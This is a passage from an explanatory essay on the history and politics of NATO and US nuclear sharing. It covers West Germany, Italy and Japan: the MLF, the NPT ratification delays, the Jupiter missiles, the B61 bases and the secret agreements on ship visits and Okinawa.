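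In the version discussed from 1963, the fleet would have had 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each, 200 in all. Each crew would have come from at least three countries, so that no government could seize a ship and use it. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, and the other main participants would probably have had one too.

The Multilateral Force (MLF) offered Bonn a part in a fleet whose Polaris missiles could reach the Soviet Union, whereas many of the nuclear weapons already in West Germany had such short ranges that they would have exploded on German soil, East or West. Joining would also have brought West Germany closer to the status of Britain and France than nuclear sharing did. Adenauer had some reason to want this, since he did not entirely trust the French bomb and told the French ambassador that he wondered "against whom it is conceived".

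However, the fleet was flawed as a deterrent, because giving more governments a veto could never make firing more likely. If five governments each had a veto and an independent 80% chance of agreeing to fire in a crisis, the chance that all five would agree would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real figure might have been higher, since the governments would have influenced one another. But an ally that doubted whether the Americans would use their weapons had no reason to feel safer if the Americans still had to consent. The MLF mainly offered West Germany a share in planning and some prestige.

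Kennedy pressed for the MLF because he thought the alternatives were worse. He warned the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that if it failed, the Germans might turn to a secret arrangement with France and eventually to a bomb of their own. His intelligence services had little evidence for this. In June 1963 the State Department's intelligence chief reported in *Franco-German Military Nuclear Cooperation* (Hughes, 1963) that he had found no proof that the two countries were working on nuclear weapons together, though he admitted that the information was scanty and often ambiguous.

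Britain tried to obstruct the MLF. Krieger attributes this to a fear that London would have to put its own weapons into a European force on equal terms with France. De Gaulle also disliked the idea. The Soviet diplomat Georgi Kornienko said that contact with the weapons would give West Germans "the nuclear disease", and he preferred a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy, stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and the project faded. NATO later gave Bonn a permanent place in its Nuclear Planning Group, where it could discuss the weapons without owning any.

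Trachtenberg thought the more important settlement had already taken shape by 1963, without a formal treaty. West Germany would remain non-nuclear, American troops would stay there, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. He believed Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany had done much to cause the Berlin crisis that began in 1958. Krieger gives that fear less weight. He thinks Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also wanted to impress opponents at home and worried about East Germany's economic weakness. He cites another historian's conclusion that Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin was "ninety percent improvisation".

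### Signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

When the United States and the Soviet Union began to agree on the NPT, many West German conservatives thought the treaty came at Germany's expense. Adenauer, by then out of office, compared it to the wartime American plan to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Alois Mertes, a diplomat who later became a minister, expected the treaty to leave Germany permanently inferior to Britain and France. He also thought it would expose the country to Soviet blackmail as American protection weakened.

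West German leaders also objected to the NPT because of unification. In 1961 the British and Americans had proposed discussing West Germany's non-nuclear status with Moscow, and Adenauer had resisted with French help. According to Badalassi and Gloriant, he wanted to save that concession for real negotiations about unification. The NPT required Bonn to make it without getting anything in return. In the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a briefing paper for a trip to Adenauer's funeral, American officials traced all of Bonn's objections to "one basic unspoken consideration". This was West Germany's reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever while the Soviet Union refused to compromise on unification.

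American officials put a good deal of effort into persuading West Germany to accept the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. A chronology in the National Security Archive lists three American meetings with West German representatives on 27 January 1967 alone, including one between the American ambassador and Willy Brandt, then the foreign minister. The Americans also supplied interpretations of the treaty, including one under which a future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of a member such as France. West Germany therefore kept the distant possibility of belonging to a European nuclear power, though it could not have nuclear weapons of its own.

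Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the treaty on 28 November. Unlike Adenauer, he saw little value in holding out. He believed that the Nazi past obliged Germany to renounce nuclear weapons openly, and he needed Moscow's trust for his Ostpolitik, a policy of improving relations with the Soviet bloc.

But when Brandt's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it declared that it did so on the understanding that NATO would continue to ensure West Germany's security and that the treaty would not hinder European unification. Rühle describes the signature as contingent on continued American extended deterrence. The declaration did not bind the United States, but it carried weight because the treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. West Germany had indicated in advance that losing NATO's protection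 might be such an event.

West Germany did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 2 May 1975. Its civilian nuclear industry worried that inspectors would learn its secrets, and the government first wanted an agreement that let the European Community's own inspectors carry out many of the inspections.

Months after Bonn signed, relying on American protection, President Richard Nixon told his National Security Council that the nuclear umbrella in NATO was "a lot of crap" (Frühling and O'Neil, 2017, *Nuclear weapons, the United States and alliances in Europe and Asia*). The remark was private, so it did not weaken the umbrella at the time, but it suggests that Mertes's doubts had some basis.

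### The Euromissile crisis

By the mid-1970s the superpowers had roughly equal numbers of long-range missiles and were negotiating limits on them. The Soviet Union then began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the United States. US-Soviet arms control did not cover it.

Schmidt, who had opposed nuclear weapons in 1958 and was now chancellor, argued in a lecture in London on 28 October 1977 that Soviet and American equality in long-range weapons would neutralise them and make any Soviet advantage within Europe more important. The Soviet Union might threaten West Germany with weapons that NATO could match only by firing missiles from America, and a president might refuse to do that because it would put American cities at risk. Specialists called this separation of European security from American security "decoupling".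 In 1979 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, added to the worry by telling NATO leaders to stop asking for strategic assurances "that we cannot possibly mean".

The obvious answer was to put American missiles in Europe that could hit the Soviet Union. Schmidt's government had raised the alarm but did not want to be the only host, so it would not go ahead until Belgium, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands agreed to take some of the missiles. Frühling and O'Neil record that it also refused to let German forces operate nuclear-armed cruise missiles, which surprised Washington and many other allies.

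On 12 December 1979 NATO adopted the double-track decision. It would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles from 1983, but would reduce or cancel the deployment if talks with Moscow succeeded. All of the Pershings would go to West Germany. Krieger thinks NATO offered to negotiate largely to help Chancellor Schmidt, who faced an election and a restless party. Krieger also calls the offer a dangerous precedent, because it gave the Soviet Union four years to frighten the West German public.

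Supporters and opponents of the American missiles in West Germany both worried about decoupling, the separation of American security from Europe's. Supporters reasoned that Moscow would probably retaliate against the United States if the missiles struck Soviet territory, so it could not confine a war to Europe. Opponents feared that the missiles would let Washington fight a limited nuclear war in Europe without American cities being hit. Neither side could test its theory, because both theories depended on what a Soviet leader would do after American missiles had hit his country.

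Schmidt lost power in October 1982, partly because many in his own party rejected the deployment. His Christian Democratic successor, Helmut Kohl, supported it. Although the missiles were quite unpopular, Kohl won the March 1983 election with 48.8 per cent of the vote. French president François Mitterrand, a Socialist, backed him. The Bundestag approved deployment on 22 November 1983. The first Pershings arrived within days, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks.

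Four years later, on 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the missiles along with all other American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To help the negotiations, Kohl had already promised to scrap 72 older West German Pershings, which carried American warheads.

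Some conservatives in Bonn disliked the treaty because it left West Germany with short-range weapons, the ones most likely to explode there. A saying at the time was "the shorter the range, the deader the Germans." But removing the new missiles did not cause another crisis, as it should have if the tie between American and European security had depended on them. By 1987 the Soviet Union was giving up its SS-20s as well, and Bonn was less afraid of Moscow. Schmidt's theory may therefore have been right in 1977 and no longer have applied ten years later.

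### The price of unification

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and unification suddenly became possible. The two German states then negotiated with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, the four powers that had occupied Germany after the war. All six signed the Two Plus Four Treaty in Moscow on 12 September 1990.

In Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty, the two German governments reaffirmed that they renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and declared that a united Germany would do the same. This wording closes the territorial gap in the 1954 pledge. The treaty also has no withdrawal clause, so withdrawing from the NPT would not release Germany from the commitment. The historian Detlef Junker, in his preface to Krieger's lecture, describes the renewed renunciation as probably the most important precondition for international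 recognition of unification.

Adenauer had wanted to trade Germany's nuclear option for unification, and something like that trade took place in 1990, after his death. But West Germany had already given up most of the option in 1969, and the Soviet Union agreed to unification mainly because it was losing its hold on Eastern Europe. The pledge to remain without nuclear weapons made a united Germany easier for its neighbours to accept.

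Reunified Germany could also choose its own alliances, and it stayed in NATO under American protection. Its air force still trains to carry American nuclear bombs. But Article 5 of the Two Plus Four Treaty bans stationing foreign troops or nuclear weapons in the former East Germany, so any American bombs in the country must stay in the west.

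## What do Italy and the other hosts of American bombs control?

Between 1960 and 1963, Italian officers could physically prevent the launch of 30 American nuclear missiles. Italy has hosted American nuclear weapons ever since, but it has probably never again had as much control over any of them.

### The missiles with two keys

Italy agreed in 1959 to host American Jupiter missiles, which could reach deep into the Soviet Union from southern Italy. Italian air force crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. A launch needed two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an Italian, so neither country could launch without the other.

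In January 1962 the Italian and American governments agreed that no American nuclear weapon in Italy could be used unless both authorised it. But Nuti (2011), a historian in Rome, points out in *Italy's Nuclear Choices* that NATO's policy was to follow such arrangements only if there was time, and by the 1960s the warning of a nuclear attack had fallen to 15 minutes or less. Nuti concludes that only the Jupiters had a physical second key. For all other weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles and artillery, Italy depended on American goodwill.

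Italian leaders accepted these weapons mainly to improve their position within NATO. One diplomat had observed in 1953 that only countries with access to nuclear weapons would make the alliance's crucial decisions, and hosting was the easiest way to get that access. In November 1958 Adolfo Alessandrini, Italy's representative at NATO, wrote that Italy was for the moment "closer to the nuclear club than France is", because it had agreed to host warheads and France had not yet built one. He hoped to use this against a French plan for France, Britain and the United States to run the alliance. He also expected the advantage to fade once the United States could hit the Soviet Union with missiles fired from its own territory.

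Alessandrini admitted that hosting the missiles made Italy's position more dangerous in a war. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Nuti, Italy wanted to enter NATO's inner circles at little cost to the treasury, rather than to use the weapons to guarantee its security. Rome also got Washington to pay for much of the Jupiter deployment and asked it to avoid publicity because Italy had a large Communist opposition. Nuti doubts that this opposition shaped the policy itself, since the left never mobilised enough people to block a deployment.

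### How Rome lost its key

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey if the Soviet missiles left Cuba. Khrushchev was mainly interested in Turkey, but Italy's Jupiters had to go as well. In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti explain that Washington could hardly call the missile obsolete in one country and keep it in another. McNamara also expected Italy's consent to pressure the Turks.

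Only nine American officials knew about the deal, and none of them told Rome. In Paris on 13 December, McNamara suggested to the Italian defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, that the Jupiters be replaced with something less vulnerable to sabotage or attack. The replacement would be Polaris missiles on American submarines in the Mediterranean. His military argument was reasonable, but it concealed that the deal was the reason for the hurry. In January the officials managing the matter agreed to say "replacing" the missiles and avoid the word "withdrawal".

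Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani asked Kennedy and McNamara directly on 16 January 1963 whether there had been a trade with Moscow. Both denied it. Fanfani's cabinet approved the removal of the missiles eight days later, and the US Air Force dismantled them that spring in an operation called Pot Pie. Burr and Nuti describe the operation in a second article.

The denials convinced few people. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January and reported that "almost everyone" he met suspected a deal. President Antonio Segni was annoyed that Washington had waited three months to tell his government. Andreotti called the removal a "graphic step backward" for Italy's part in nuclear defence. He would have liked a second key for Polaris but knew it was impractical. The Italian navy had already fitted four launch tubes to a cruiser, the *Garibaldi*, in the hope of getting some Polaris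 missiles.

Italy's key let it veto the firing of the Jupiter missiles, but Italy had no part in the bargain that removed them. The United States asked for Italy's consent, and some American officials thought they could not act without it, but by then Kennedy had made his promise to Khrushchev.

### Six years to ratify the NPT

The NPT did even more damage to Italy's ambitions. The American draft of late 1966 barred the transfer of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out a force owned jointly by NATO, such as the Multilateral Force. Italian governments had hoped for such a force for a decade. In a chapter of *Nuclear Italy* (Bini and Londero, 2017), Nuti describes a widespread feeling of betrayal in Rome.

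Fanfani, by then foreign minister, wrote in his diary that almost everyone at the Supreme Defence Council meeting of 20 February 1967 opposed the treaty, and that President Giuseppe Saragat seemed ready to support an Italian bomb. Other ministers objected, and the council dropped the idea. The diary gives only Fanfani's impression of Saragat, but it is the first source Nuti found that mentions the discussion.

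Italy signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1969 but delayed ratifying it. At first it had a good formal reason, because like West Germany it was waiting for Euratom, the European atomic energy community, to agree on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They reached agreement in April 1973. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg then ratified the treaty, but Italy still held back.

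Meanwhile, Italy was doing several things that would have been useful to a country that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. It took a stake of nearly a quarter in EURODIF, a French-led uranium enrichment project, and looked for fuel for a nuclear-powered navy supply ship. It also developed the Alfa, a rocket that could reportedly carry a one-ton warhead 1,600 kilometres. Nuti suspects that the government was testing how much the treaty would allow. But he accepts that much of the enrichment work had ordinary economic reasons, including worries about future supplies of reactor fuel.

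When India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, opponents of the treaty took this as proof that it had failed. Roberto Gaja, the foreign ministry's most senior official, argued under a pen name for a new category of state, able to build a bomb quickly but committed not to. On the other side, 142 physicists wrote to the ministry demanding ratification. American and West German diplomats pressed Rome as well, and Canada, a possible supplier of uranium, made future nuclear cooperation conditional on ratification. Italy was also promised an almost permanent seat on the IAEA's board. It ratified the treaty on 23 April 1975.

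Nuti thinks the fear of alienating Washington may have been decisive. Italian governments had hosted American weapons partly to become closer to the United States, and by 1975 they needed that closeness too much to give it up for a bomb they might never build.

### Where the bombs are now

The only American nuclear weapons left in Europe are B61-12s, guided bombs dropped from aircraft. Neither Washington nor NATO publishes the number. In *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are 100 to 120 and give the following figures for the six established bases.

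| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them | Move to the F-35A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s | Not yet listed |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados | Shelters under construction |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados | First aircraft expected in 2027 |
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s | First aircraft expected in 2027 |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As | Completed in June 2024 |
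| Incirlik, Türkiye | 20–30 | American aircraft, none permanently based there | Türkiye is not buying it |

Italy therefore probably hosts more of the bombs than any other country except perhaps Türkiye. Some bombs may also have arrived at Lakenheath, an American air base in eastern England, though construction there is unfinished.

Every country that plans to carry the bombs, except Türkiye, is buying the F-35A, an American stealth fighter. Germany has ordered 35 and is reportedly considering another 15, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy at least 12 and join nuclear sharing. It will base them at Marham, near Lakenheath, but the jets may not be ready to carry the bombs until the mid-2030s.

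### From the vault to the aircraft

The United States keeps custody of the bombs in peacetime. They are stored in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters, where a lift can raise them to the aircraft. Each vault can hold four bombs but normally contains one or two. At the bases where allied pilots would fly the mission, a small US Air Force unit controls and maintains the bombs, while the host country helps protect the base.

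NATO's published procedure would require approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of the allies, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister before anyone could use a bomb. The president's authorisation matters most because the weapon contains a permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Kennedy ordered these locks for weapons in Europe, and Burr and Nuti record that in 1963 his officials expected to hold back bombs for Turkey's new fighters until the locks were fitted.

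If the order came, the Americans would unlock the bomb and release it to the host's air force, whose crew would load it and whose pilot would fly it to the target. Other allies would help with ordinary aircraft, for example by attacking air defences. The allies practise this every autumn in an exercise called Steadfast Noon, which involved 71 aircraft from 14 countries in October 2025.

The host's main power is to keep its own pilots on the ground. This power is the closest equivalent to the old Jupiter key, and hosts have it at Ghedi, Büchel, Kleine Brogel and Volkel. The pilots at Aviano are American, so Italy could object to the use of its territory there, but it might have very little time to do so. Türkiye has protected itself by not letting the United States base fighter-bombers permanently at Incirlik, so American aircraft would have to fly in first to collect the bombs.

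Hosts can also turn down new weapons, ask Washington to remove the ones already there, or refuse to take part in a nuclear strike. But no host can use a bomb on its own, and none can stop the president from hitting the same target with a missile from a submarine.

### A seat at the planning table

The allies have a better chance of influencing the president before a crisis, and the Nuclear Planning Group exists partly for this purpose. NATO created it in December 1966, after McNamara proposed closer consultation, and its ministers first met in April 1967. The Multilateral Force had just collapsed and the NPT was being negotiated, so Washington needed something else to offer West Germany and Italy. Both received permanent seats beside the United States and Britain, while smaller allies took turns.

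Every NATO member except France now belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group. In it, the allies' defence ministers discuss which weapons NATO needs, where to keep them and how governments would consult before using them, and they work by consensus. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, remains the final authority and that nuclear-armed members keep control of their own forces.

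The group did give allies some influence over general rules. Britain and West Germany largely drafted the guidelines it adopted in 1969 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons.

The Euromissile decision was less encouraging for Italy. As early as 1978, its delegates to NATO's High Level Group, which prepares the planning group's work, supported new missiles. But the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany settled the crucial points among themselves in Guadeloupe in January 1979. Italy was not invited, even though it had been in the planning group from the beginning and France had never joined.

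The Italian foreign ministry linked the snub to Italy's willingness to take some of the missiles. Italy also seems to have been the only Western European country to insist on a real second key for them, but it did not get one. Nuti judges that hosting earned Italy some credit as a responsible ally, but that equality with the other European powers "remained a mirage".

### Is nuclear sharing legal?

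Articles I and II of the NPT ban the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them. Hosting American bombs is fairly easy to reconcile with this ban while the bombs are locked in American vaults, but harder once an American unlocks one and an Italian or German pilot takes off with it.

Washington prepared an answer while negotiating the treaty. In interpretations it gave its allies in 1967, it said that the treaty did not cover the deployment of weapons on allied territory, because there would be no transfer until a decision to go to war, and that the treaty would no longer apply at that point.

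Critics find this too convenient, because the treaty makes no exception for war and its preamble is about preventing nuclear war. Russia and China also object to the training, because pilots from non-nuclear states spend years preparing to do what the treaty forbids. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has called on nuclear-armed states to stop sharing nuclear weapons under any security arrangement.

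NATO replies that the United States keeps custody of the bombs in peacetime. It also argues that sharing was no secret when the treaty was drafted. That argument is strong against Russia, because the Americans showed their interpretations of the treaty to Soviet negotiators, who accepted it anyway. It is weaker against the non-aligned states, because Washington published the interpretations only in July 1968, when it sent the treaty to the Senate, and by then about sixty countries had signed.

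Russia has also damaged its own case by making a similar arrangement with Belarus. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has supplied missile launchers and is building what looks like a warhead store there, though they are unsure whether any warheads have arrived. Russia is thought to keep control of any warheads it sends, and NATO defends its own arrangement on the same grounds.

No court has ruled on any of this. The American reading fits the treaty's negotiating history better than its wording, and the hosts seem comfortable with that. Italy once fought hard against the treaty, but according to Dall'Arche it now regards the treaty as the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation, and it continues to take part in nuclear sharing.

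### Are the bombs useful?

Sceptics argue that the bombs have little military value. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at roughly 3,700 warheads, and the bombs make up only about 3 per cent of it. The aircraft would have to leave from a few well-known bases, which an enemy could attack first, and then fly close to their targets. A submarine could usually hit the same targets more safely. Similarly, the American Joint Chiefs expected in 1963 to cover the Jupiters' targets just as well without those missiles.

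NATO's behaviour supports the sceptics. It has made large cuts in its bombs without waiting for Russia to match them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *US Nuclear Weapons in Europe* pointed out when the estimate was still 150 to 200 bombs. At Incirlik, the number has fallen from 90 in 2000 to between 20 and 30. NATO would hardly have kept so few if it had thought it needed to match Russia's estimated 1,000 to 2,000 warheads for shorter-range weapons.

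The bombs have become more useful, however. The B61-12 is more accurate than older versions, and the F-35A is harder to detect than older aircraft. The bombs also give an American president a limited response that does not require launching a long-range missile, which Moscow might mistake for the start of an all-out attack. American aircraft could provide most of this advantage without Italian or German pilots.

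Supporters of nuclear sharing therefore tend to make the political argument that the bombs bind the alliance together. Hosts share the cost and the danger, so they cannot easily leave the unpleasant part of deterrence to the United States. The building work at Büchel alone may cost as much as €1.95 billion. Spending this much is fairly good evidence that the German government means to stay in the arrangement.

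It is less clear that the bombs bind the United States. American transport aircraft could remove them quickly, and the Pentagon has reportedly reviewed plans to take them out of Türkiye because of security concerns. Türkiye's relations with Washington became bad enough for removal to seem sensible, despite the bombs at Incirlik. Italy also stayed just as firmly in NATO after it lost the Jupiter missiles, which Segni called a "symbol of Italian determination" to help defend the West. But Italy kept many other American warheads, so this was only a partial test.

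Britain's decision to join is harder to explain with the political argument alone. It already has nuclear missiles on submarines and a permanent place in NATO's planning, so it needs neither the reassurance nor the status that Italy wanted in 1958. Its government called the new aircraft the biggest strengthening of its nuclear posture "in a generation". The government seems to think a smaller nuclear option is worth having, even though Britain will need an American president's permission to use the bombs.

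## How is Japan protected with no nuclear weapons on its soil?

Japan relies on the same American arsenal as Germany and Italy but hosts none of it, whereas German and Italian pilots train to drop American bombs stored in their own countries. The weapons that protect Japan are on submarines, at bomber bases and in missile silos elsewhere. Japanese governments have said since 1967 that they will not allow nuclear weapons into the country, but during the Cold War American warships regularly brought them into Japanese ports, and the Japanese government avoided asking about them.

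### The promise of January 1965

Japan's first security treaty with the United States, signed in 1951 on the same day as the peace treaty, let the Americans keep forces in Japan and use them to defend it, but did not oblige them to do so. The 1960 treaty added that obligation in Article V, and Article VI let the Americans keep using their bases.

Japan could hardly host nuclear weapons openly, as Italy did, after the atomic attacks on two of its cities. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. Tens of millions of Japanese then signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

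China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, while Tokyo was hosting the Olympics. Eisaku Sato became prime minister the following month. In December he told the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, that if a neighbour had nuclear weapons it was only common sense to have them too, although the Japanese public was not ready for the idea.

Sato met President Johnson in Washington on 12 January 1965. Johnson told him that if Japan needed the American nuclear deterrent for its defence, the United States would provide it. Sato wanted this but explained that he could not ask for it in public, so the communiqué mentioned only the American commitment to defend Japan against any armed attack.

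The next day Sato was more specific, telling McNamara that he expected the United States to retaliate immediately with nuclear weapons if China went to war with Japan. He said that building facilities for the weapons on Japanese land would be difficult, but that the Americans could use weapons at sea.

He may have talked about a Japanese bomb partly to get this promise. If so, he gave up little for it, since he had no weapons programme to abandon. But his remarks to Reischauer were consistent with later private comments, and Washington had good reason to take them seriously.

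### Three principles and four policies

In December 1967 Sato told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. These are the three non-nuclear principles. Sato was negotiating for the return of Okinawa, the southern islands that the United States had governed since the war, and the opposition wanted to know whether the United States would remove its nuclear weapons from there.

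Sato soon worried that the principles might restrict Japan too much. In January 1968 he presented them as one part of a four-part policy. Japan would also work for nuclear disarmament, develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and rely on the American nuclear deterrent against nuclear threats. At least in his mind, Japan could renounce nuclear weapons only as long as another country's nuclear weapons protected it. A year later he told an American ambassador that the principles were nonsense. In 1974 he won the Nobel Peace Prize, partly for adopting them.

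The Diet endorsed the principles in a 1971 resolution (Lu, 2026, *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*). The resolution is not a law, so a government that broke the principles would face a political penalty but probably not a legal one. The NPT gives firmer support to the first two principles but not to the third, since NATO countries that host nuclear weapons also belong to the treaty.

### Ships in port

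When Japan and the United States revised their treaty in 1960, they agreed that the United States would consult Japan before making major changes to US forces in Japan or their equipment. Japanese ministers told the Diet that this covered all nuclear weapons, including those on visiting ships. They argued that there could be no nuclear weapons in Japan because the United States had never asked to bring any in.

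But the two governments had also drawn up a confidential record of their discussions, under which the consultation rule would not affect existing procedures for ships entering Japanese ports. American warships already carried nuclear weapons into those ports, so the United States concluded that they could continue without consulting Japan. The Americans took "introducing" a weapon to mean storing or installing it on land.

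Japanese negotiators may have understood the record differently. In April 1963 Reischauer explained the American reading to the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, who did not object. But Japanese ministers kept giving the Diet the old answer, even after Reischauer, by then retired, told a newspaper in 1981 that nuclear-armed ships had been calling at Japanese ports.

This arrangement suited both governments, because the US Navy refuses to confirm or deny whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because Washington would not say whether the ship was nuclear-armed, and the United States then suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. Japan had much more to lose from a similar dispute.

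### The Okinawa minute

Okinawa was a harder problem because the United States stored around a thousand warheads there in the late 1960s. In November 1969, Sato and Nixon announced that the islands would return to Japan in 1972 in a way consistent with Japan's non-nuclear policy.

Nixon and Sato also signed a secret minute under which Japan would agree without delay if, in a great emergency, the United States consulted it about bringing nuclear weapons back to Okinawa. The United States would keep the storage sites there, including those at Kadena and Henoko, ready for use. Kei Wakaizumi, the scholar who had negotiated the minute for Sato, disclosed it in a book in 1994, but Japanese governments denied that it existed. Sato's family kept his signed copy, which became public in 2009.

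The Democratic Party of Japan, which had just ended decades of nearly continuous conservative rule, ordered an inquiry that year. Its foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, had officials search the archives and appointed a panel of scholars, who reported in March 2010. They found that no clear agreement on ship visits had existed in 1960, but that the Japanese government later learned how the Americans interpreted the record and chose not to challenge them. The panel called this a secret agreement "in the broad sense".

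The panel accepted that Sato had signed the Okinawa minute but doubted that it was a secret agreement, since he seemed not to have passed it on to his successors. This reading is generous, because the Americans had kept their copy and the promise could still have mattered in a crisis.

By 2010 ship visits had lost most of their urgency as an issue, because in 1991 President George H. W. Bush had ordered short-range nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines. Okada told a Diet committee that the government would keep the three principles. He said that if Japan could not be secure without a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed ship, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it, at the risk of its political future, and explain its decision to the public. Every later government has adopted this position, according to *Japan Considers Adding an Emergency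 Exception* (Hung, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Japanese press reports.

### The studies of a Japanese bomb

While Sato was announcing the principles, his cabinet's research office paid a small group of academics to examine whether Japan should build nuclear weapons. They finished the first part of their study, on technology and cost, in September 1968 and the second, on strategy and politics, in January 1970. The public learned of the study only in 1994.

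The academics thought Japan could make a few plutonium bombs without great difficulty, but that a useful arsenal would be much harder. Japan had no large plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel and no missile guidance system, and it imported its uranium under agreements that allowed only peaceful uses.

The group concluded that nuclear weapons would not make Japan safer. Its strategic objection was geographical. Japan's people and industry are concentrated in a narrow strip of cities, so a few hydrogen bombs could destroy the country, whereas China could disperse its people and weapons over a vast territory. A Japanese arsenal would also alarm Japan's neighbours, damage relations with Washington and divide the Japanese public.

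Britain's example weakens the geographical argument. Britain is also crowded, but it put its missiles on submarines, although that was well beyond Japan's means in 1970. The diplomatic argument depended on the American umbrella, because the risk of damaging an alliance is a reason not to build a bomb only if the alliance is worth keeping. A later government that had lost faith in Washington could therefore accept most of the study and still conclude that Japan should build nuclear weapons.

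Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. As in West Germany and Italy, part of the delay was over inspections. The government wanted terms as favourable as those Euratom was negotiating for its members. Conservatives in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) also disliked indefinitely giving up the option of building nuclear weapons while China kept its own.

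Washington helped overcome that resistance. In August 1975 President Gerald Ford publicly told Prime Minister Takeo Miki that the United States would defend Japan against an armed attack, "whether by nuclear or conventional forces". Johnson had made his promise in private ten years earlier. Miki could now show his party a public version before the vote.

### Protection from a distance

The United States can retaliate for an attack on Japan with nuclear weapons based elsewhere. Submarines hidden in the Pacific carry long-range missiles that can reach China, North Korea and eastern Russia. Bombers can fly from Guam or the United States, and Japanese fighters sometimes escort them on training flights. Land-based missiles in the American interior can also reach the region.

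The United States keeps large conventional forces in Japan, with about 55,000 troops in the country and an aircraft carrier based at Yokosuka, near Tokyo. These forces help defend Japan and also act as a tripwire, because an attack on Japan would probably kill Americans and draw the United States into the war. The bases also give Washington a selfish reason to protect Japan, since fighting a war in East Asia would be very hard without them.

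Japan has less control over nuclear decisions than the NATO countries that host American nuclear weapons. It cannot block a nuclear strike by grounding its own pilots or withholding a second key, and it has no equivalent of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. It does hold regular talks with the United States through the Extended Deterrence Dialogue, which the two governments set up in 2010. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (2026), lists nuclear and missile defence policy, arms control and the regional balance among the subjects discussed.

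Senior officials and officers attend the U.S.-Japan Extended Deterrence Dialogue, and the Americans have used the meetings to show the Japanese delegates the weapons. The 2023 session took place at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement on U.S.-Japan Extended Deterrence Dialogue*. The base houses the B-2 stealth bomber. In June 2024 the delegations met at F. E. Warren in Wyoming, a base for land-based missiles, as Asia Business Daily reported in *US and Japan Express Concern Over China's Nuclear Force Expansion*. The two countries' foreign and defence ministers met in Tokyo that July to discuss extended deterrence.

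In December 2024 Japan and the United States also completed guidelines for extended deterrence. They have not published them, saying only that they strengthen existing procedures for consulting each other and coordinating public messages. According to Japanese press reports, Tokyo can use these procedures to give its views on whether the United States should use nuclear weapons. A president would be free to ignore those views, and a missile attack might leave no time to hear them, but officials who have rehearsed the consultation should at least know whom to call.

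Japan and the United States held their most recent Extended Deterrence Dialogue in Tokyo on 8 and 9 June 2026. In the *Joint Statement on the June 2026 Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States reaffirmed that it would defend Japan with "the full range of U.S. defense capabilities, including nuclear". The delegations also rehearsed a crisis in a tabletop exercise and visited the *Kirishima*, a Japanese missile-defence destroyer, at Yokosuka. The U.S. pledge is much more explicit than what the 2026 National Defense Strategy offered NATO, though it is also only a statement.

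### Forty-four tonnes of plutonium

Japan's civilian nuclear industry is another kind of insurance, because it gives Japan more nuclear latency, or capacity to build nuclear weapons, than any other protected ally. Japan can enrich uranium and separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and it is the only state without nuclear weapons that has both an industrial reprocessing plant and such a large stock of plutonium. It held about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, according to a government report that Global Times cites in *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*.

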